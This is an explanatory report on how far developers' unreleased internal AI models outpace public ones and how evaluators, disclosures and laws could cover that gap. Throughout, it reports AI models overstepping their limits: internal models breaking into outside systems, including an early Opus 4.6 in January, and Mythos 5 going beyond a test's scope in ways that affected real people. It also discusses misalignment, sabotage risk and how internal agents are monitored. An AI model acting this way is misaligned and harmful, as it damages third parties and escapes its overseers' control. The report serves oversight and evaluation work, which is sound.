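OpenAI's internal models were still ahead after it released Astra. Also on 8 September, the company published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and credited it to a next-generation model "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra". Five days earlier, it had called Astra the most capable model it had ever "broadly deployed". Both descriptions can be true. Evaluators should read phrases such as "broadly deployed" and "generally available" literally, because they do not rule out a stronger internal model.

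### When the same lag hides a larger gap

The amount of capability behind a given lag depends on how fast AI is improving. Suppose the length of task that the best models can complete doubles every d months, and the public gets each level of capability L months after the developer's staff. Over those L months, the internal model's task length will have doubled L/d times, so:

internal task length ÷ public task length = 2^(L/d)

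| Lag | Doubling every 6 months | Every 4 months | Every 3 months | Every 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 3 months | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| 6 months | 2.0 | 2.8 | 4.0 | 8.0 |

If the doubling time falls from six months to three, a constant three-month release lag puts internal models ahead by a factor of 2 instead of 1.4. To keep the factor at 1.4, the developer would have to halve the lag. It could therefore point to an unchanged release schedule while its internal models moved further ahead.

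VibeCodeHQ gives a doubling time of about four months for the length of tasks Claude can handle. At that rate, with Mythos Preview's lag of three and a half months, staff could have given their model tasks about 1.8 times as long as those the public's model could handle.

Even if the factor stays constant, the gap in hours grows as models improve. With a factor of 1.4, an internal model can do 14-hour tasks when the public one can do 10-hour tasks, and 140-hour tasks when the public one reaches 100 hours. That extra week of work may or may not matter more than the extra four hours did, depending on whether any dangerous task takes between 100 and 140 hours.

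The formula assumes smooth progress, so it fails when a model makes a sudden jump. On 24 February 2026, it would have given a factor of only 1.1, using the 19 days since the release of Opus 4.6 as the lag, but the difference on the index was about six months of ordinary progress.

### The Riemann hypothesis and other results from unreleased models

Outsiders can also learn about internal models from the results that companies publish. On 20 November 2026, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. According to Mills, Alpöge used an unreleased "research" version of Claude. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean community certified it as correct the next day, so outsiders can be sure of the result without trusting Anthropic's account of the model.

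The proof sets a lower bound on what Anthropic's best model, computing resources and staff could do together, but not on the gap between that model and the public one. To measure the gap, someone would have to show that the public Fable 5.2 fails at the same problem with the same resources. Fable 5.2 might have needed far more attempts, or might have been unable to complete the proof.

Inference could account for a large part of the success. A computer can check each step, so a model can keep trying until an attempt works. A model with a 0.1% chance of completing a difficult step on each attempt has a 63% chance of completing it within 1,000 attempts. A weaker model with a 0.01% chance per attempt has only a 10% chance within 1,000 attempts, but reaches 63% with 10,000. A model that would probably miss a proof on a small inference budget may therefore find it on a larger one.

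OpenAI has indicated that its Navier–Stokes result came from about 10,000 agents working at the same time (Liberty, 2026, *Living One Model Ahead*). If each agent used tokens at the rate in Parekh's example of a research run, which costs $1,250 over 36 hours, the 10,000 agents would cost about $12.5 million for every 36 hours at list prices. Few outside evaluators could afford that, even if the model were on sale.

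Human guidance is harder to measure. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs at thezvi, quotes Alpöge in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) as describing how he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". An expert's early choice of approach can save a model from exploring many dead ends, and someone without Alpöge's training might have got much less from the same model. But mathematicians had worked on the problem for more than 150 years without success, so expert guidance alone was not enough.

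Anthropic could separate these causes by changing one at a time. It could run Fable 5.2 with the same budget and guidance, run the research version with a much smaller budget, and run it again without Alpöge's suggestions. Fable 5.2 came out before the proof, so it can't have learned the answer in training. The test would also have to deny it internet access so that it couldn't look the answer up.

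Companies choose which successes to announce, and outsiders rarely learn how many other problems a model failed to solve. The results therefore show what an internal model can do at its best but give little evidence of how reliably it can do it.

Companies sometimes produce evidence about this gap by accident. Mills reports that unreleased models were responsible for the hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to SiliconANGLE, Anthropic also disclosed that three of its models, one of them unreleased, had carried out cyberattacks during internal tests. The unreleased model's attack proves little about the gap, because the other two models managed similar attacks.

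### Is the gap small, and is it growing?

The best evidence for a small gap is Anthropic's account of Model 2, in which the company had little reason to understate the model's abilities. The model was about a month ahead on the index, and Anthropic didn't consider it a leap like the one to Mythos Preview. Since June 2026, the company has also released a new version of its best public model every two or three months.

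Some gaps are also smaller than they look. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, but *How good is Mythos?* points out that the public Opus 4.6 was already very close to completing it. A test that records only whether a model finished would show a large difference between two models that were a few steps apart.

Anthropic's data up to September don't show accelerating progress either. The company thinks Mythos Preview's jump raised its capability trend once without making it steeper. If so, the capability gap for a given lag is no larger than before. But Anthropic admits that its indicators of faster AI research take time to respond and could miss a very recent acceleration.

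The argument for a widening gap is that developers can use a model before anyone else has it. Patel expects the lag to grow, and also expects faster progress to make each month of lag a larger gap in capability. Liberty asks whether a company's private lead compounds faster than it spreads to competitors. If an unreleased model helps build its successor before rivals catch up with it, they will still be behind after the older model is released.

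There are already signs of this. OpenAI said other models played a significant role in supervising Astra's training, a first for the company. Thibault Sottiaux, the head of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, said Astra was probably the company's biggest competitive advantage before its general release. He said it had let his team move some plans forward by six months, from mid-2027 to the company's autumn developer conference. Sottiaux had a product to promote and presumably mentioned the plans that benefited most, so his account doesn't show that OpenAI as a whole gained six months.

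Anthropic's figures put a rough upper limit on how much a company gains this way. In August, the company estimated that AI had sped up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. The speedup from using an unreleased model instead of a public one must be smaller still. A company in that position that had a model three and a half months early would therefore gain less than three and a half months of extra progress during that time. A gain close to that limit would still be large, especially if the company repeated it with every generation.

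By late November, the anonymous sources in Mills' article described a much larger gap than Anthropic had reported in the summer. They said both Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models "far more powerful" than their public ones, and that recent breakthroughs had shocked researchers. The Riemann proof and the Navier–Stokes solution make these claims more believable. The gap probably grew during the autumn, but neither the sources nor the proofs show by how much, since part of the improvement could have come from larger inference budgets.

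Anthropic could provide a much better estimate by publishing CoBench scores for the research version of Claude and for Fable 5.2, on the same problems and with the same token budget. It would also need to publish the date when staff began using each model.

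## What tests of the released model miss, and what access would show it

Even if Anthropic published those CoBench scores, outsiders would still not know how the research version of Claude behaves in the company's own systems, or what harm it could do there. A test of a released model leaves out five things:

1. stronger models that the developer has not released
2. what the same model does without its safeguards
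3. how the model behaves with the permissions it has inside the company
4. how the developer uses the model to build its successors
5. any harm that the model does before its release

A larger evaluation budget doesn't help with any of these. The evaluator needs a different kind of access.

### How internal use differs from a product

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes three differences between a model that serves customers and one that its developer uses internally: how the developer configures the model, how much control its users have, and what they use it for.

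Staff often work with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, instead of the product with safeguards. An internal model may also have permissions that no customer could give it, such as reading the company's private code or starting a training run. Internal use can lack safeguards for a long time. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on 133 million chats with contractors between May 2025 and April 2026. A tester with a customer account could not have discovered this.

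Customers use a model through an interface that meters and logs their requests. Some of the developer's employees can rewrite the model's standing instructions, or connect several models so that one decides when to call on the others. Kwon and Casper warn that such combinations can behave in ways that none of the models would alone. These internal systems also change continuously, because no customers need a stable version, so even a thorough test of one may be out of date within weeks.

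Internal models also do higher-stakes work, including analysing detailed user data and designing experiments for the next model. Suppose a model makes a harmful change in one of every 10,000 coding tasks. A 200-task test would find no harmful changes 98% of the time. If the company gave the model a million tasks, it would make about 100 such changes, and some could be in the code that trains or tests its successor.

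Some risks begin before staff use a model. METR pointed out in January 2025 that a company can withdraw a product or stop using a model internally, but thieves can still steal the weights for as long as they exist. It compared AI developers with laboratories that study dangerous pathogens, which need strong security long before anyone applies their research.

In 2026, models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were testing internally, some of them unreleased, broke into other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 was responsible for one such incident in January 2026. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February and discovered the incident in August. Testing at release would have been too late to prevent the incident, and six months of public use did not reveal it.

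Products also produce warning signs that internal models don't, as Kwon and Casper note, because customers complain, researchers publish tests and journalists investigate.

### Five levels of access

Evaluators can ask for more access than the usual API gives, up to an embedded assessment. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) uses this term for a review in which evaluators get employee-like access to the developer's systems, staff and documents.

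| Access | Question it can answer | Cost | Security risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public interface | What can customers do with the product? | Tokens and the evaluator's time; almost nothing for the developer | Very low, because the evaluator gets nothing that a customer can't |
| Pre-release interface | What will the model be able to do at launch? | Technical support from the developer, and a rushed test for the evaluator | Someone could steal the evaluator's login details and use an unreleased model |
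| Model without safeguards | What could it do for staff, a thief or someone who defeated the safeguards? | A special version of the model, vetted evaluators and a secure place to test it | A leak would give outsiders an unguarded model, and the test itself could cause harm |
| Internal documents | Does the developer's evidence support its conclusions? | Weeks of expert reading, and the developer's time to prepare and clear material | Trade secrets or details useful to attackers could leak |
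| Embedded assessment | How does the developer use and control its models in practice? | Weeks or months of work on both sides, office space and computing | Evaluators learn more secrets, some by accident, but sensitive systems can stay on the premises |

Anyone can repeat public tests, but they are becoming harder to design. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports from tests of public models that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

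Early access doesn't solve that problem. Before Mythos 5 launched, METR (2026) ran it through an API on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly set an upper limit on its capabilities. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, and METR concluded that it would need more hard tasks to find the limit. METR also judged that the model probably couldn't fully automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this partly on past trends and a small amount of information from Anthropic.

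An interface can also give outsiders access to models that aren't about to go on sale. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models. Such access is the most direct way to fill the first gap in the list, and evaluators don't have to work in the developer's office to get it.

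Testing without safeguards shows what the weights can do, but gives the evaluator more responsibility. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines a hacking test that AISI ran on Mythos 5 with the model's cyber safeguards off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test's intended scope in ways that affected real people and organisations. AISI has since changed its standard set-up for such tests.

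Private documents can reveal doubts that a developer leaves out of its public account. Anthropic's public August report put the speedup of its research at less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate more likely too high than too low, but still considered a speedup of more than two plausible. METR, which had access to the private version, calculated 1.97 from one of the main indicators. Two is therefore a less reliable upper limit on the speedup than the public version suggested.

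Reviewers can also find that a developer's evidence is too weak for its conclusion. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found this about Anthropic's February argument that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. The conclusion may still have been correct.

An argument that a released model poses little risk may fail for an internal model, which has no record of public use. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 was very low, partly because the public had already used the model for weeks.

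A higher level of access doesn't always include the lower ones. When METR and Redwood Research went to OpenAI's offices in the summer of 2026 to investigate the attack on Hugging Face, they could not send requests to the model involved. An evaluator should therefore ask for specific models, records and people, rather than assume that "embedded" access covers them all.

### Seven questions to settle before an embedded assessment

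Inspectors already work on site in nuclear power, banking and food production. METR ran the first such assessment of a leading AI developer in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks testing how Anthropic monitors its internal agents. The pilot uncovered several unknown weaknesses, including one that METR called "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of the company's infrastructure. Charnock and colleagues set out seven questions for developers and evaluators to agree on beforehand:

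| Question | Options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What can evaluators examine? | Monitoring of internal agents; the agents' permissions and security controls; model alignment (whether models pursue the goals their developers intend) | All three, at a minimum |
| How do they gather information? | Through systems, staff and documents | All three, with access equal to that of employees who do similar work |
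| How long does the assessment last? | A fixed period, a flexible period or continuously | Continuously |
| When does it take place? | When the developer chooses, at regular intervals, after particular events or unannounced | Continuously, with extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
| What terms govern it? | Rules on access, security, independence and legal protection | Agree on all of these in advance |
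| What do evaluators publish? | Nothing, a statement that the review took place, a summary or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every three months |
| Who hears about serious problems? | Nobody in particular, a senior safety employee, an independent body such as the board, or the government | The senior employee first, then the board, and in time the government |

The three recommended areas of study mainly cover risks from internal use, and none would directly show how much more capable an internal model is than the public one. An evaluator who wants to measure that gap has to add it to the study's scope.

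Charnock and colleagues want developers to grant any request for information unless they have a specific reason to refuse, and to tell the evaluator the reason. Being on site also makes it easier to ask follow-up questions. When METR and Redwood Research were at OpenAI, they asked how the company had put together the data they were analysing, then requested a fuller set of transcripts to make up for gaps in the first.

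Even employees can't read everything, however. After discovering the January incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts of its models' activity. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. Six evaluators each reading 100 transcripts a day would need about 60 years to read those. The search found four incidents, so random sampling would be little use. If each incident took up one transcript, a random sample of a million would have less than a 1% chance of including any of them.

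Evaluators therefore have to use AI for much of the reading and check that the search works. Anthropic's first search missed a set of relevant transcripts, which the company noticed only while assembling material for METR. The work can also be expensive. The investigation at OpenAI covered about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries. It took six days on site instead of the planned two, and the AI analysis cost about $400,000.

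The case for continuous assessment is that internal systems change too quickly for occasional reviews to stay accurate. Charnock and colleagues suggest regular reviews of flexible length as a temporary substitute if a developer won't agree to continuous assessment. Unannounced visits would make it harder for a company to change its practices just for the evaluators.

Developers worry most about the terms of access, because evaluators may overhear conversations or see work unrelated to the review. Companies can limit this risk by giving evaluators company laptops, keeping them away from unrelated work, checking what they take away, and requiring a waiting period before they join a competitor. With strong enough rules, an evaluator might pose less risk to trade secrets than an employee, who may be free to move straight to a competitor.

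The legal risk is harder to remove. A US court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach, and an AI evaluator's notes could become evidence in the same way. As long as assessments are voluntary, a company can avoid this risk by refusing them.

Charnock and colleagues would let developers remove sensitive information from published reports, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Evaluators would state whether the missing material affected their conclusions. Charnock and colleagues also mention exit clauses, which could let a developer withdraw before the findings are published. If a contract has such a clause and no report appears, the public can't tell whether the evaluators found no problems or the developer withdrew to hide them.

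The last question matters because evaluators usually can't force a company to act. Under the proposal, a named senior employee would be responsible for the company's response, and the company would publish a plan for adopting the recommendations. Serious or unresolved problems would go to the board or a similar body.

### What developers have promised

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to ongoing embedded evaluation. OpenAI's Sam Altman then promised independent evaluators employee-like access too. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed only general support.

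*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is too small and too close to the company for this role, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with similar ties would have to decline the audit.

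The objection about authority is the most serious, because even a well-staffed and fully independent team would depend on the company's permission. METR can damage a company's reputation by publishing what it finds, but it can't order the company to stop using a model. Embedded assessment is therefore better for gathering evidence than for controlling what a company does.

### METR's review of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report

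METR's work on one report shows how much the terms of access affect a finding. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a LessWrong post, the report is 186 pages long and covers three threats: misaligned models, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low in February.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports that rating with eight main claims. Two of them are that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Most of the argument concerns Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2. Anthropic also considers a misaligned model less likely to cause catastrophic harm through customers' use than through internal use, so a product test examines the setting that the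 company considers less dangerous.

METR published its review of this part of the report on 20 October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their work as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal risk report. Anthropic could have blocked publication or removed any of the text, but it made no redactions. During the company's review, METR made minor changes in response to comments but changed none of its conclusions. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the report's methodology but affirmed that the risk is low.

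Reviewers with only a report can judge whether the argument is sound and whether the evidence, as described, supports the rating, but they can't check whether the evidence is accurate or complete. That would have required, for example, testing Model 2, interviewing the staff who use it or reading transcripts that the report did not mention.

The lack of redactions is reassuring about this review, but the veto makes it harder to draw conclusions from published reviews in general. Suppose half of all reviews are unfavourable and a developer blocks half of those. Two-thirds of the published reviews would then be favourable, even if none had redactions. METR has published criticism of Anthropic, including its verdict on the February report, so the company doesn't block all criticism, but outsiders can't tell whether it has ever blocked a review.

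The terms changed while the review was in progress. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. It wants evaluators to hold no shares in the company they assess and to have the expertise to recognise when a test has gone wrong. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, said that repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

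Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that six METR researchers get company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic gave up its veto over publication, but can still require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted content.

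These terms did not apply to the October review, because Anthropic had engaged the reviewers before it announced them.

### What METR learned inside Anthropic

METR had already begun a deeper study of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, staffing and AI use.

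METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. On Anthropic's capability index, the estimate was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, but was very unsure.

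If the estimate is right, a release lag of the same length now means that outsiders miss about twice as many points of progress on the index as before. That is more worrying than Anthropic's September view that Mythos Preview had raised its trend only once. However, a large jump near the middle of a short period could raise the average rate even if growth was steady before and after it.

The public can't check most of the reasoning behind this estimate. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a broader right than the one it described on 15 October. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that it could speed up other AI developers. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but much of the redacted evidence had several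 plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently.

The chair of a British parliamentary committee later asked Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December and declined to provide the full report or the missing information. White accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify and called it a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

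Bot Mutiny also reports that, midway through the study, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. Senior US bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they have supervised. A similar rule would reduce AI evaluators' incentive to please a possible employer.

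The study still produced a finding that METR could hardly have reached from outside. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on the same access, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold for this kind of risk. The October review dealt with a different part of the report, so comparing the two reviews doesn't show how much the extra access changed METR's opinion.

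### Wording a finding to match the access

Besides the usual record of the configuration, a finding should state the kind of access and claim no more than that access can support. These examples use invented results:

| Access | A finding it could support |
|---|---|
| Public interface | "In November, the public model solved at least 30% of the tasks with its safeguards on and 50 million tokens per attempt." |
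| Pre-release interface | "An early version solved 12 of 20 tasks in a five-day test. We did not test the version that went on sale." |
| Model without safeguards | "With its cyber safeguards off, the model completed 60% of the attacks. Ordinary customers do not have this version." |
| Internal documents | "If the developer's evidence is accurate and complete, it supports a rating of low risk. We did not check the evidence ourselves." |
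| Embedded assessment | "Between August and October, we found no serious failures in the three systems we examined. The developer refused two of our requests for data." |

Readers would wrongly assume that the pre-release finding applied to the product if its second sentence were left out. A list of refused requests is just as important for an embedded assessment, since readers may otherwise think that the evaluators saw everything.

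In June 2026, METR judged that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks. Its tests could not set an upper limit on the model's capabilities, and they did not cover models that Anthropic trained later. The headline "METR finds that Anthropic's AI cannot automate AI research" would therefore overstate the result. It would turn a judgement of probability about one model into a certain claim about everything Anthropic has, and it would omit the conditions on the automation.

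## Reading developers' disclosures and knowing what the law requires

Developers' own documents are as easy to misread as an evaluator's findings. In one document, Anthropic raised a risk rating and disclosed an unreleased model, Model 2. The OECD's *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an international database of AI incidents, links the two by giving safety concerns as the reason Anthropic won't release Model 2. But Anthropic told Axios that Model 2 was one of many exploratory versions it never meant to release.

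Internal models appear in a system card only if the developer chooses to mention them, so a risk report is the better place to look for them. Readers of either document should check what date the evidence runs to, which models the developer names, what it has redacted and which comparisons it leaves out.

### Reading the August 2026 risk report

Anthropic published its risk report on 14 August, but the report covers only the period to 15 July, as The Next Web noted, so its newest evidence was 30 days old when the public first saw it. Anthropic (2025) took 67 days to go from the evidence cutoff to the final version of a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4. The company issues risk reports every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE. With a 30-day delay, the newest published evidence is four to seven months old when the next report comes out. If the length of task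 that models can complete doubles every four months, it more than triples in seven.

The cutoff also affected the comparison with public models, because it fell nine days before the release of Opus 5, which nearly matched Model 2 on the company's capability index. Someone who assumed the report described the gap between Model 2 and public models in mid-August would have overestimated that gap, at least on that index. The cutoff suggests that staff were already using Model 2 by 15 July, a month before the public heard of it.

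A report on all of a developer's models may not describe each one. Anthropic gave results for only two internal models. The contents page of an earlier Anthropic report lists an appendix of all Claude models, sorted by release date. Readers can check whether such a list has any entries without a release date.

Another entry on the same contents page reads only "[Appendix redacted]", so readers can't even tell what the appendix is about. In its risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic says it redacted text where it would increase the risk of misuse, or would reveal commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit to justify that. The company's technical employees could read the redacted parts. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic also planned to show the redacted parts of the report to some outside reviewers. A redaction is less worrying if someone outside the company has read the text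 and judged the reason for removing it.

A risk rating can stay the same while the evidence for it gets weaker. Anthropic kept its rating for automated AI research at "low" in August, but with less conviction, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company's best task-based tests no longer registered improvements, a problem that had already affected the February report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff to judge whether Opus 4.6 could easily automate the jobs of entry-level researchers. Even if the company had chosen the 16 at random and all of them had agreed, up to 17% of their colleagues could have disagreed, at 95% confidence.

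Developers can also revise old ratings. Anthropic retroactively worsened its rating for known types of chemical and biological weapons after it found the gap in its filters for contractors' chats. A reader of the earlier report could not have known that the rating depended on a safeguard that was partly switched off.

thezvi credits Anthropic with revealing a lot that it did not have to disclose, but makes that favourable judgement on the assumption that the company isn't silently omitting the worst. The report itself can't settle whether that is so. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, acknowledged the problem in September. "We are still the ones choosing what to include and omit," he wrote, in a line quoted by Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*.

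### How OpenAI's and Google's disclosures differ

Anthropic published scores for one unreleased model. OpenAI has been more open about how heavily its staff use AI, including the median researcher's use of $2,400 a day, but it described the model behind its Navier–Stokes solution only in general terms. OpenAI has also disclosed that its researchers used Codex to monitor and debug a Codex training run, as Charnock and colleagues note in their paper on what developers should disclose about internal models.

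Charnock and colleagues cite the benchmark results that Google publishes with a new model, which describe a product and not its internal use. Google also let METR test its most capable internal models in early 2026, so outsiders have some evidence that doesn't come from the company. These disclosures don't put the three companies' internal models on a common scale.

Two figures from the same company can also measure different things. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview made its staff four times as productive on average, but estimated that its research sped up less than twofold overall. Both could be true, because faster staff still have to wait for experiments and available chips. The productivity figure is therefore a poor guide to how quickly the company's models are improving.

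### What Charnock and colleagues want developers to disclose

Charnock and colleagues propose 15 questions that every leading developer should answer. They count a model as internally deployed if it does privileged work inside the company, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining key infrastructure, even if customers can use the same model.

| Category | What the developer would disclose |
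|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models are related to public ones; scores on a few public benchmarks; the share of internal inference that goes to internally deployed models; major differences in capability, for example in hacking |
| Use | The kinds of task; how long models work without human direction; the share of changes to training systems that a human expert reviews |
| Safety measures | The safeguards; how the company has tried to defeat them; results from tests of misalignment and of how easily people can monitor the model |
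| Governance | Prohibited uses; rules for employees; the behaviours the company watches for and how it would respond; how it updates its practices; roughly how many employees have access, and how senior they are |

An evaluator who has tested only a public model would benefit most from knowing how that model is related to the developer's internal one, because the relationship determines how far the test results apply to the internal model. Charnock and colleagues add that this information would help outsiders trace a trait from one generation of models to the next. The commercial risk of disclosing it is that rivals could learn of a new training run long before the release. Developers could reduce that risk by telling auditors and regulators first and the public after a short delay.

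The suggested benchmarks are RE-Bench, which tests machine-learning research, and SWE-Bench Pro, which tests software engineering. Developers would report their scores after each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes first. The tests take a lot of computing and are difficult to run reliably, but developers already publish such results for new products, so the extra work should be manageable.

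A more serious problem, which the paper acknowledges, is that the best models may soon score too high on these benchmarks to be told apart. Model 2's clearest lead was on Anthropic's private CoBench test, and two public benchmarks might have shown little of it. The scores would also need a stated token budget.

The share of inference that a developer uses internally is the disclosure most closely tied to cost. Charnock and colleagues want developers to report it as a monthly average, measured in arithmetic operations, chip-hours or tokens. They argue that this would help outsiders predict what internal models can do.

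The choice of unit makes a large difference. Suppose an unreleased model generates 10% of the tokens that staff use and needs five times as much computing per token as the other models. Its share of the computing is:

(0.1 × 5) ÷ (0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1) = 36%

A company could truthfully report 10% or 36%. The figure also wouldn't isolate unreleased models, because under the paper's definition a public model that does privileged work counts as internally deployed. Developers would have to report unreleased models separately, in units of computing, along with the total, for the disclosure to be useful in estimating the internal-public gap.

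Companies have a commercial reason to resist publishing this share, because it would show rivals how they divide their computing. A sharp rise could also prompt those rivals to speed up their own automated research. The paper suggests publishing broad or normalised figures and giving the exact ones to regulators, or to outside experts bound by confidentiality agreements.

The security risks mostly concern safeguards, because detailed descriptions could help an attacker, or a misaligned model with access to the text, get around them. Charnock and colleagues therefore recommend publishing general summaries and sharing the details only with trusted reviewers. They concede that this can't fully protect a company from embarrassment if regulators dislike what they learn. This weakens any voluntary scheme, because the companies with the most worrying practices have the strongest reason not to take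 part.

### Legal duties on internal use

Laws in California, New York and the European Union deal with internal models to some extent, but most of the information goes to officials, not the public.

| Rules | What triggers a duty | Who gets the information | When | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A large developer's internal use of a frontier model, with a review before it uses the model "extensively" | The state's Office of Emergency Services | Risk summaries every three months, or on another reasonable schedule; critical safety incidents within 15 days | The developer's safety framework, but not the summaries |
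| New York's RAISE Act | Similar, but limited to New York | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | Risk summaries every three months; incidents within 72 hours | The developer's safety framework, but not the summaries |
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Placing a general-purpose model on the market, or putting an AI system into service for the company's own use | The European Commission's AI Office | A Model Report when the model goes on the market; serious incidents at any stage | At most a summary, in most cases |

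California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, has the clearest provisions on internal use. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must assess and manage catastrophic risk from using their own models, including the risk that a model will evade their oversight, and publish a framework explaining how they do this. Each quarter they send the state a summary of their assessments, which is exempt from the state's public records law.

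New York's law takes effect in January 2027. It resembles California's SB 53 on internal use, according to Kwon and Casper's comparison of the laws as of January 2026. New York also requires developers to register, so officials at least know which companies the law covers. The New York law lacks California's protections for employees who report dangers.

In Europe, the AI Act sets the duties, and the Code of Practice gives companies that sign it a way to meet them. A signatory's report on a model must describe how the company uses the model, including "its use in the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models". If a company sells a model in Europe and also uses it to build a successor, the AI Office should therefore hear about both uses. If the model is never sold, the main document is the company's general safety framework, which contains much less about any particular model.

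Kwon and Casper read the AI Act as covering systems that a company puts into service for its own use. The main exception is for systems developed and used solely for scientific research and development. A company that also used its model to write code for products could hardly claim that exception. It would have a better argument if it used the model only to run experiments, even though that use could speed up AI development the most.

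### Why officials could still miss an internal model

Unclear scope is one of three gaps that Kwon and Casper identify. Neither American state defines "extensively", so a developer could reasonably disagree with officials about whether a month-long trial by 50 researchers counts. California may clarify such points as it implements the law. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ziosi (2026) expects California's choices to affect AI governance well beyond the state. A proposed federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, had a larger gap when Kwon and Casper examined it, because officials could enforce it only after a company had released a system externally.

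Another gap exists because the rules treat a model as a finished product, while companies change their internal systems continuously. Neither state specifies which changes require an update between quarterly summaries. If Anthropic had sent California a summary the day before its staff started using Mythos Preview, the next would not have been due until late May, more than six weeks after the first outside partners received the model. In Europe, a company must reassess a model when its capabilities change materially, but the company decides what is material.

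The third gap is that officials depend on the developer for nearly everything they know. California and New York require summaries but not the underlying test data, and neither state can independently verify the summaries. The proposed federal law would let officials demand code, data and weights, but they would first have to know which company to investigate. By contrast, drug companies in the United States must submit their trial plans before testing begins.

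Short deadlines for reporting incidents don't solve this either, because they run from when the developer discovers the incident. Anthropic didn't discover the January break-in by an early version of Opus 4.6 until August, so even if the law had covered it, neither a 15-day nor a 72-hour deadline would have required a report before then.

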